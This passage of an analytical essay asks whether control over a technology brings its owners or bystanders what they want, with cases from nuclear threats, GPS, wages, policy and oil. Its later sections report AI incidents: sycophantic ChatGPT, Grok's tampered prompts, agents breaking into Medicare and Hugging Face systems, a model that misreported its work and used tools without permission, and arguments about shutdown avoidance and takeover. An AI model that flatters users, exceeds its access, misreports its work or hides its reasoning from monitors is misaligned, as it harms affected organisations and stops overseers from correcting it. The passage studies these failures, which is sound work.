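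The ten cases only loosely fit the distinction between expected and surprise threats. Two of the four threats with an element of surprise succeeded, compared with one of the other six. Japan's surrender is also hard to credit to the threat alone, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima.

The researchers disagree about whether Soviet threats worked in the Suez crisis. In November 1956 the Soviet Union sent Britain and France letters that hinted at rocket attacks, and both soon withdrew from Egypt. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the letters as two successful threats. Downes and Glaser count the episode as a failure because Britain and France very probably withdrew for other reasons. In the terms Barry used for voting, the Soviet Union was successful but not decisive. It hinted at a nuclear attack and got the outcome it wanted, but American pressure would probably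 have brought about the withdrawal anyway.

Part of the wider dispute may come from treating all nuclear crises as alike. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that they work in different ways, so a study's results depend heavily on which crises it includes and how it classifies them. This could explain why some researchers have found no effect, others a limited effect and others a substantial one.

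### What the owners mainly wanted

Even the findings most favourable to nuclear weapons don't support Baruch's confidence. In Kroenig's data, the state with the larger arsenal fell short of its goals almost half the time. North Vietnam and Iran had no nuclear weapons, yet North Vietnam refused an American demand to stop aiding the Viet Cong, and Iran held American hostages for more than a year. Their control over the aid and the hostages mattered more than the American nuclear arsenal.

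The record looks better if nuclear states mainly wanted to avoid being attacked. Nobody has conquered a nuclear-armed state or overthrown its government by invasion, but several have been attacked. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991. Pakistan and India fought in Kashmir in 1999 although both had nuclear weapons. All of these attackers stopped well short of trying to destroy the other state, and deterrence may be one reason.

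It is hard to tell how much of this security came from the bomb, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without it. Sweden and Switzerland considered building nuclear weapons and decided against it, and nobody has invaded them either. The case for deterrence is stronger for countries with powerful enemies next door. Sechser and Fuhrmann think India is unlikely to launch a full-scale invasion of Pakistan, because Indian leaders would have to take a nuclear threat seriously if their troops were marching on Islamabad.

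Owning nuclear weapons also carries a danger that success rates don't measure. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet test in 1949, there would have been about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. As with severe reactor accidents, the absence of a nuclear war so far doesn't show that the risk is small, and the states that own the weapons could still have a good chance of being destroyed within a century.

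## Benefits that reached people without control

Billions of people rely on GPS, the American satellite navigation system, though hardly any of them have a say in how it works. States that own nuclear weapons, by contrast, control a powerful technology but often fail to get what they demand.

### A military signal for everyone

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver measures how long the signals take to arrive, normally from four satellites, and uses this to calculate where it is. Receivers don't transmit anything to the satellites, so an extra user costs the American government nothing.

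The US military built GPS and still runs it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civil aircraft could use GPS free of charge. But the military kept the best accuracy for itself through a feature called Selective Availability. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a US government briefing, the satellites sent slightly wrong clock signals and orbital data, following a code that let authorised users remove the error. Everyone else got positions that could be about 100 metres off, and the error varied in a way that stopped them from quickly averaging it out.

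The military switched this feature on in March 1990 but set the error to zero that September, during the build-up to the Gulf War. American forces were short of military receivers and had bought thousands of civilian ones, so the error would have misled their own soldiers. The military restored the error in 1991. Meanwhile the US Coast Guard, another part of the government, was setting up radio beacons at known positions to undo it. Each beacon compared its true location with its GPS reading and broadcast the correction to ships.

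President Clinton ended the degradation of GPS signals on 1 May 2000. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) said that civilians would be able to locate themselves up to ten times more accurately. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market for GPS applications would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion within three years.

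The government gave up little by making this change. The White House said it added no costs, and Clinton made it on the recommendation of his Secretary of Defense. The journalist Ramon Lopez reported at the time that the military also had permission to bring back the error in a particular region. American companies sold much of the equipment, and Europe was planning a rival system, which would be harder to justify if GPS worked well for everyone.

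*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (2019), a study by the research institute RTI International, estimated that GPS had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2017. GPS users were lucky in the technical sense that they got the outcome they wanted without determining it, but their luck was well founded because it depended on what the US government, which controls GPS, wanted.

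People who don't control GPS could still lose its benefits if the US government changed its mind. The government states that it has no intention of ever again using the feature that deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate, and in 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without that feature, according to the official web page *Selective Availability*. Giving up the equipment is more reassuring than a promise, because a later president can't reverse it overnight. But the government can still jam the signal locally or switch satellites off.

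The European Union, Russia and China all run their own navigation satellites, at a cost of many billions of dollars. Their citizens could already use GPS for free, so these governments evidently thought it was worth the money to avoid depending on American goodwill. These systems also protect people who control none of them, because many phones now combine signals from several systems.

### How much innovators keep

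Taxpayers fund GPS, but people buy most of the technology they use from companies seeking a profit. Suppose a manufacturer finds a way to make a window for $60 instead of $100. While its rivals still spend $100 per window, it can charge $99 and keep nearly all of the savings. Once they copy the method, the companies can undercut one another to win customers, and the price falls towards $60. The savings then go to buyers, although they had no part in the invention and nobody involved needed to care about them.

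In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. He used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He reasoned that profits should have risen with productivity if innovators kept the gains, and that otherwise the gains should have gone to other people through lower prices or higher pay.

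That figure combines two estimates. Innovators kept around 7 per cent of the gain at first, and this share faded by about 20 per cent a year as others caught up. A simplified version of the calculation is

share kept = *a* × *d* ÷ (*d* + *f*)

where *a* is the initial share, *f* is the rate at which it fades, and *d* is the rate at which people discount future gains, after allowing for growth. With *a* at 7 per cent, *f* at 20 per cent and *d* at 9 per cent, innovators keep 2.2 per cent. If *d* is only 3 per cent, they keep 0.9 per cent, because the distant future, when their advantage has gone, counts for more.

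Nordhaus's exact figure deserves little weight. He had to separate the profits of innovation from the ordinary return on capital, which nobody can observe directly, and even a small error could greatly change such a small result. He also credited innovating firms with all growth in productivity, though some of it came from public research and foreign ideas. His data end in 2001, and sellers may keep more of the gains now. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) that American firms' prices rose from an average of 21 per cent above the cost of producing one more unit in 1980 to 61 per cent above it in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of that rise, but sellers' share may have grown if the estimate is even partly right. Still, even if Nordhaus's figure were five times too low, innovators would keep only about a ninth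 of the gains.

A company that keeps 2 per cent of the value may still make every decision about the product. It serves people because it needs them to buy, so people it doesn't need have little protection. A window factory's customers can go elsewhere if the windows are bad, but a neighbour who breathes its smoke has no purchase to withhold. People without money can't attract a seller either. Nordhaus's estimate also groups together everyone who isn't an innovator, so a large gain for buyers can hide a loss for the workers whom a machine replaces.

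### The weavers' two machines

Cotton weavers in early industrial Britain gained from one new machine and lost from another, though they controlled neither. According to the Stone Center (2026), a research centre at MIT, spinning machines came first and made yarn cheap. Weavers benefited at first because the owners of these machines needed them to turn the yarn into cloth. Then factories adopted the power loom, which did the weaving itself. Its owners didn't need handloom weavers, whose wages and working conditions deteriorated.

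David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, believed that machinery would necessarily benefit workers, but he changed his mind after watching the weavers' living standards collapse.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use cases like this to argue that higher productivity doesn't automatically raise wages. In their account, most British workers gained little from industrial machinery for decades, while working hours grew longer and cities grew filthier. The gains spread later in the nineteenth century, when new industries such as the railways created new kinds of work, and when workers formed unions and won the vote. Their paper *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) argues that automation can raise wages if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or if other industries hire enough people. Even then, Acemoglu and Johnson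 think wages are unlikely to rise when workers can't push for a share of the gains.

### Did wages really stand still?

Historians have argued about the wages of this period for well over a century, and their estimates differ enormously.

- Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (1983) found that workers' real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices, nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850.
- Charles Feinstein (1998) found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.
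- Gregory Clark (2005), who studied building workers, found larger gains than Feinstein.
- Robert Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 but real wages by only 12 per cent.

Much of the difference comes from prices. Historians know roughly what a bricklayer earned in a day, but they must also decide what his family bought, what it paid for rent and clothes, and how many days he worked.

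Nicholas Crafts pointed out in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022) that living standards can stagnate even when employers aren't keeping a larger share of what workers produce. If a mill worker's pay rises by 10 per cent while the price of cloth falls by 20 per cent and the price of food rises by 5 per cent, the worker's pay has risen by 37.5 per cent measured in cloth, which is what matters to the mill owner, but by less than 5 per cent measured in food. Crafts found that labour's share of national income changed little, and he advised economists who want an example of machines shrinking that share to look elsewhere.

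If Crafts is right, mill owners were less to blame for low living standards than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. But power may still have mattered. Until 1846 the Corn Laws kept grain expensive by restricting imports, and the Parliament that maintained them was full of landowners who sold grain.

The timing of wage growth is also a difficulty for *Power and Progress*. In Allen's figures, real wages grew faster than output per worker from about 1840. Most working men in the towns couldn't vote until 1867, nor farm labourers until 1884, and unions had no secure legal status until the 1870s. Allen's explanation is that factory owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital to raise the demand for labour. Bargaining power probably didn't start the wage gains, though it may have increased the later ones. It is a more plausible cause of the shorter hours and safer workplaces that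 came through legislation, since an employer who cut hours alone risked losing business to one who didn't.

Whatever these averages show, historians on every side agree that the handloom weavers suffered badly. A weaver who was 30 in 1815 was 55 before wages in general began to climb, and his trade was disappearing.

### Getting the policies other people want

People can also be affected by a government they have little control over. The political scientist Martin Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. He estimated support among people with low, middle and high incomes (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) and checked whether the change happened within four years. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page used the data to compare the influence of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups.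 They found that average citizens had little or no independent influence. If two proposals were equally popular with the affluent and with interest groups, the one that average citizens preferred was hardly more likely to pass.

Gilens and Page had written that ordinary Americans often win, as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory", but many newspapers took their findings to mean that ordinary Americans always lose. Gilens (2015) repeated the passage in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a reply to a critic.

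Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6 per cent of them and disagreed on the other 185. A government that obeyed only the affluent would therefore still have sided with middle-income people about nine times in ten.

| | Became policy | Did not |
|---|---|---|
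| **Only the affluent majority in favour** | 40 | 67 |
| **Only the middle majority in favour** | 20 | 58 |

The affluent won 98 of these 185 disagreements, or 53 per cent, and the middle won 87. Proposals that only the affluent favoured passed 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those that only the middle favoured. In most of the middle's victories, policy stayed the same, which is the easiest outcome to get from the American system. The affluent didn't always want what people imagine. For example, they favoured access to the abortion pill RU-486 when the middle opposed it, and they got it. The poor did somewhat worse than either group.

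Branham and colleagues give every win equal weight, whether it is a tax reform or a minor regulation. Their data also exclude proposals that never got far enough for a pollster to ask about them. If the very rich keep some ideas off the agenda, the data will overstate everyone else's success.

### Was it really a coincidence?

It is clearer that average citizens got their way than that they lacked influence. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that the best-known evidence for their lack of influence is a statistical illusion. Gilens had focused on proposals where support differed between income groups by more than 10 percentage points, since those seem to show whom politicians obey.

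A reader commenting on Gelman's *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026), a blog post about the article, gives a hypothetical example in which politicians weigh the rich and the poor equally, so that a proposal's chance of passing is the average of its support in the two groups.

| | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal 1** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
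| **Proposal 2** | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| **Proposal 3** | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| **Proposal 4** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a researcher keeps only the proposals on which the groups differ, proposals 2 and 3 remain. Support among the poor rises from 30 per cent for proposal 2 to 70 per cent for proposal 3, but each has a 50 per cent chance of passing, so neither the poor nor the rich seem to have any influence.

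In Gilens's data, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were also more likely to pass than others with the same level of support. If a similar pattern raised proposal 2's chance of passing to 60 per cent and lowered proposal 3's to 40 per cent, the rich would appear to have influence and the poor would appear to have negative influence.

Enns checked whether this tilt could explain Gilens's result, which measured influence at 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same tilt, in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method typically gave 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor. When Enns adjusted the real data for the tilt, the figures became 0.31 and 0.33.

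But this doesn't prove that politicians listened to the poor. Enns also simulated data in which only the affluent had influence, and his corrected method still showed the poor having influence, because the two groups want such similar policies. He concludes that Gilens's data can't be used to determine which income group politicians follow. The data do show that policy follows the wishes of the public as a whole about as closely as it follows those of business groups.

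Andrew Gelman, a statistician, suggested to Enns that the tilt sounds much like the usual view that the rich have an edge. Enns doubts that it is an advantage. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor wanted to cut $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The tilt made that cut more likely, although most of the affluent opposed it too. He thinks politicians' own views, organised interests or the very rich may explain the tilt. In that case the affluent would partly be bystanders too, whose preferences happen to be closer to those of the people with real power. "Affluent" here means a family on about $155,000 a year in 2022, such as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, rather than a small ruling elite.

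In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agrees with Gilens that middle-income and affluent Americans both get the policies they favour fairly often, and that relying on a coincidence of preferences would be worrying for a democracy. So American policy is good evidence that people can do well when they agree with those in charge, but weaker evidence that they can do well without any influence, since middle-income Americans may have had some all along.

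### When rulers stop needing taxpayers

If people benefit because a controller needs their money, work or votes, they should do worse when the controller finds a substitute. Oil is a test of this because oil money can replace taxes. A ruler who depends on taxes must keep taxpayers reasonably willing to pay, and they can demand a say in return. Oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and buy support instead. The political scientist Michael Ross and others have found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies, a pattern called the resource curse.

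Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had blamed oil for the effects of other differences between countries. A country might be both undemocratic and dependent on oil because its institutions were weak long before it began drilling. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time and found no sign that relying on natural resources made countries less democratic. They judged that at most eight of the 53 resource-reliant countries might have been affected in this way.

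In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and agreed with them about the years before the late 1970s. Most of those years provide little evidence, because only four countries produced even $100 worth of oil per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. More importantly, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the oil industry in a wave that peaked between 1973 and 1976. Before then, many rulers of oil countries received too little oil money to stop relying on taxpayers.

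After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the rate was five times as high. Many oil countries also became somewhat more democratic, which Haber and Menaldo had treated as evidence against the claim that oil hinders democracy, but countries without oil changed much more over the same period.

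This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo's long-run average, but it is less decisive about the cause. Oil prices soared in the same decade as the nationalisations, so it is hard to separate the effect of government control from the effect of governments having far more oil money. The collapse of communism then brought democracy to many countries with little oil, while much of the world's oil lay in the Middle East, where few countries became democratic, with or without oil. Andersen and Ross compare each country with its own past, which removes lasting differences between regions but not the effects of events that hit only some regions.

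The research also measures how countries are governed, not how well people live. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care from rulers they can't vote out. The foreign workers who make up most of the population get far less. Even these rulers need soldiers, officials and some public goodwill, so oil has reduced their dependence on their people but hasn't ended it. By contrast, some forecasters expect advanced AI to remove rulers' need for people altogether.

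## Deployed AI systems and the wishes of the companies that run them

A ruler could replace people with AI only if the AI did what he wanted. The companies that run today's AI systems have the best chance of getting AI to do what they want. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT, writes their standing instructions, hosts them and can withdraw them within about a day. It owns, designs, operates and sets the rules for its product, whereas different organisations do these things for a bus in Oslo. If control were enough to get the outcomes people want, a company with this much control should rarely get behaviour it didn't want.

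### Data, rewards and instructions

A company shapes a model's behaviour through data, rewards and instructions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of data and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether it fits OpenAI's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The company can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions included in every conversation.

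Training examples, rewards and written instructions all affect a model's behaviour only indirectly. The examples cover a tiny share of the questions people will ask, so the company has to test the model to find out how it handles the rest. A reward encourages any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour its designers didn't think of. An instruction can also have effects in conversations that the person who wrote it never imagined.

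Changes that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 points more than a flattering one in training, and a company makes three changes that each cut this lead by 1.2 points. After any one change, the honest answer still leads by 1.8 points, so testing the changes separately reveals no problem. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6 points and training favours it.

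### The update that flattered people

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the company wanted to give ChatGPT a more intuitive and effective personality. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, to make better use of feedback, newer data and stored information about each user. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

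After the update reached all users on 25 April, ChatGPT began to flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so this was partly a case of Goodhart's law.

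OpenAI could have stopped the update before launch. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. As in the trials of human and AI decisions, having the final say helped people only as far as they knew which advice to trust.

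Whether the update failed depends partly on whose wants count. The test users got answers they liked, at least at the time. OpenAI wanted to serve them over a longer period, and it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT every week.

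The company was much better at undoing the change than at predicting its effects. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough of the effects to rewrite the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over problems in areas such as deception or personality even if nobody could measure them precisely.

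### Two sets of instructions for Grok

Changing a system prompt is quicker than retraining a model, but it can also cause problems quickly. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. In May 2025 it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic.

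xAI already had a review process for such changes, and whoever made this one had got round it, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised further checks on its employees. It also published Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders look for odd instructions. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February as well.

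If that account is right, the prompt did roughly what its author intended, and the company failed because it didn't control its own staff. Chin and colleagues' fourth requirement for control, that the goals of a controller's subsystems match its own, covers this case. But the account comes from xAI, which had an obvious reason to prefer it to one that blamed company policy.

In July, xAI's own instructions led Grok to post antisemitic messages and praise Hitler. In its public apology, xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had brought outdated instructions back into use. Among other things, Grok was instructed to keep its replies engaging, match the tone of the post it was answering and not worry about offending people who were politically correct. It answered extremist posts with extremist replies. xAI then removed the instructions. Each might look reasonable when applied to a joke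 about football, but none mentioned the replies that the company would most want to avoid.

### An agent that nobody was watching

Millions of people could see what ChatGPT and Grok were writing, so the companies heard about it within hours or days. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. The agent was for internal use and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to research medical spending, and it broke into the portal after trying and failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency.

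OpenAI wanted research that stayed within the law, but its agent kept going when the permitted sources ran out. By 12 August the company's security team had searched billions of past training and evaluation runs and recorded the breach. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff didn't notice the email until the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

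The first account was also wrong on an important point. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. By the time it apologised later that month, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it was listing credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI still had no evidence that the agent had reached anybody's medical records. It admitted that it had handled its response badly, offered the affected agencies support and promised money for Australian cyber defences.

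OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any time if it had known what was happening. In Chin and colleagues' terms, its control loop lacked sensing. A company can also sense a problem and still not act. Eight days after the Medicare breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a different evaluation, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had reached accounts at other firms.

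In November 2026 OpenAI set out new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A fast stop would have made no difference in June, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Cutting the connection and stopping work automatically should help more, because neither relies on the judgement of whoever is on duty.

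### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI did use its power to say no in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, by October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two kinds of alignment test:

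- It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.
- It was more likely to press on without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely. The company said it would work on the safety of future models instead.

OpenAI didn't want to sell a model with these faults, so it didn't. But it had set out to make a model that was more capable and at least as trustworthy, and choosing the data, rewards and instructions hadn't produced one. OpenAI could block a result much more easily than it could get the one it wanted, like a government with a veto in the EU Council.

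The faults may also be hard to separate from the strengths. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks by itself, stopping to ask for permission or admitting that it left a step undone can lower its score. Reducing those faults might make the model less useful for the work customers want it to do. The published accounts don't establish that this is why Astra got worse, but it is what we would expect from the models of incomplete targets.

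A veto also depends on the tests behind it. OpenAI could have blocked the flattering update of April 2025 just as easily, but released it because no required test measured flattery. The company alone made both decisions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for its restraint but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Bystanders benefited this time because OpenAI's standards were high enough to rule out Astra 6.1, but they had no say in those standards, and a rival with lower ones could have released a similar model.

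### How well owners correct their mistakes

The companies corrected most of the faults they found, some within a day. This is an advantage of control, because nobody outside OpenAI could have restored the old version of ChatGPT.

Companies have also had some success in making models behave better, which is harder than withdrawing them. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI changed the training of one of its models after finding that it remembered instructions less reliably during long tasks. OpenAI says the model's alignment on such tasks improved. According to the same article, the company also tested its new monitoring by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before, and the new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour.

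That is encouraging, but the test was easy in one respect, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong in those situations, as the researchers did with the coin-seeking agent. Catching bad actions also doesn't mean the model has stopped attempting them. An owner can get acceptable results from a model that often tries to do the wrong thing, as long as the monitors are good and keep working.

Companies' checks on their models may not keep working as well as they do now. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and companies read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that the chain of thought of an Astra model OpenAI was releasing in September 2026 revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's had. OpenAI has as much power as ever to correct such a model, but it may take longer to find out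 what needs correcting.

Most people who use these products evidently think they are worth using. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, more than twice as many as in April 2025, and many of them would have left if ordinary answers often went badly wrong. For a company that mainly wants customers, this is a great success, and its control over the product surely helped. Popularity is weaker evidence about faults that users can't see, such as a break-in during training, or about faults they enjoy, such as the flattery in a version of ChatGPT that users liked when they tried it before its launch.

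### What incident reports can show

These cases show that a company can control an AI system and still not get the behaviour it wants, and the problem isn't confined to one company. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during routine tests before release.

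But nobody can calculate from these reports how often owners fail, because that requires knowing both the number of failures and the number of chances to fail. If an agent breaks into something in one run out of every 100 million, a company that carries out 2 billion runs a year should expect about 20 break-ins. Reports of those break-ins would make it look as if the company had lost control of its agents, even though 99.999999% of its runs had no break-in. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on how much damage a single failure can do.

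The number of published incidents can even point the wrong way, because it depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 100 |
| Share the company finds | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those it publishes | 80% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 8 | 5 |

Company B has five times as many incidents as company A but appears safer. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old runs, and a company that never did this would not have known there was a breach to report.

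What a company publishes also depends on how it classifies an event. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. It classified its agents' misuse of a German wiki as misalignment, for which it had different disclosure practices. The company told eSecurity Planet (*OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*) that those practices needed to expand, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour by AI systems. It has been developing its own framework, but some safety researchers doubt that a voluntary one will be enough.

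Even a full report can leave it unclear what kind of failure took place. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found cases of its own in which models attacked real systems. Nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, and the researchers weren't sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. The victim suffers the same damage either way, but preventing attacks by a model that mistakes a real system for a practice target might take only clearer instructions and a better-sealed test, while a model that knowingly attacks a real system would mean that training had gone wrong.

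Better evidence would come from people who examine a company's systems without waiting for something to go wrong. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would begin to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Assessors with this access could check randomly chosen runs to estimate how often a fault occurs. To be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than one run in a million, they would have to check about three million such runs and find no examples, and be able to recognise the fault when they saw it.

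## Who controls advanced AI, and what futures are expected to follow

Nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, so assessors can't estimate how often it would misbehave by checking a sample of its runs, as they can with existing AI systems. Forecasts about it are reasoned judgements based on theory, history and weaker systems. Forecasters disagree about who would control a superintelligence and, separately, about whether people would like the result. Some think human control is impossible and expect disaster, while others think it is quite possible and fear what the few people in control would do.

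### If nobody can control a superintelligence

The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* includes part of this claim.

In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that a responsible company or country will build superintelligence first. They say this wouldn't help, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims they intend, and an AI doesn't simply take on the preferences of the people who build it. They rate AI engineers below the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who had safety manuals, even if they neglected them, for a machine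 that physicists understood well.

They think alignment is possible but difficult because people may get only one attempt at it, as Adler explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), others who expect catastrophe also believe that once a misaligned superintelligence is running, nobody will ever be able to change its goals or regain control of it.

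Today's systems only partly support the claim that the builder's intentions don't matter. xAI's instructions changed how Grok behaved, and OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering within days, so builders have a good deal of influence, though less than they would like. The forecast will come true only if that influence fails in a system that can resist correction. Failures in systems that developers can still correct warn that this could happen but can't establish that it will.

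A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Someone who gave the pessimistic answer to each question an 80 per cent chance would put the chance of disaster at 51 per cent if the answers were independent, and at 80 per cent if they always went together. Both figures are alarming, but neither is close to the certainty in the book's title.

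In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions whether misaligned AI systems would seize power. He examines the idea that AI systems with very different aims will all seek power because it helps with almost any aim. He points out that money would help with many of his own aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe just because it found power useful. It would have to want power so much, and care so little about the harm, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Some misaligned AIs would pose no such threat, such as one that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

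Thorstad finds the same gap in mathematical work on power-seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) studied models in which most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either accept a shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to carry on three times in four. But an agent can avoid a shutdown without subjugating anyone, and counting arguments are usually weakest where they assume equal chances, as this one does.

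Thorstad also gave GPT-4o a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. The model rejected the idea and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a vague or badly worded goal is less dangerous when the system understands people. But a system can understand a rule and still break it. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal probably understood why it shouldn't.

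### The slow chief executive

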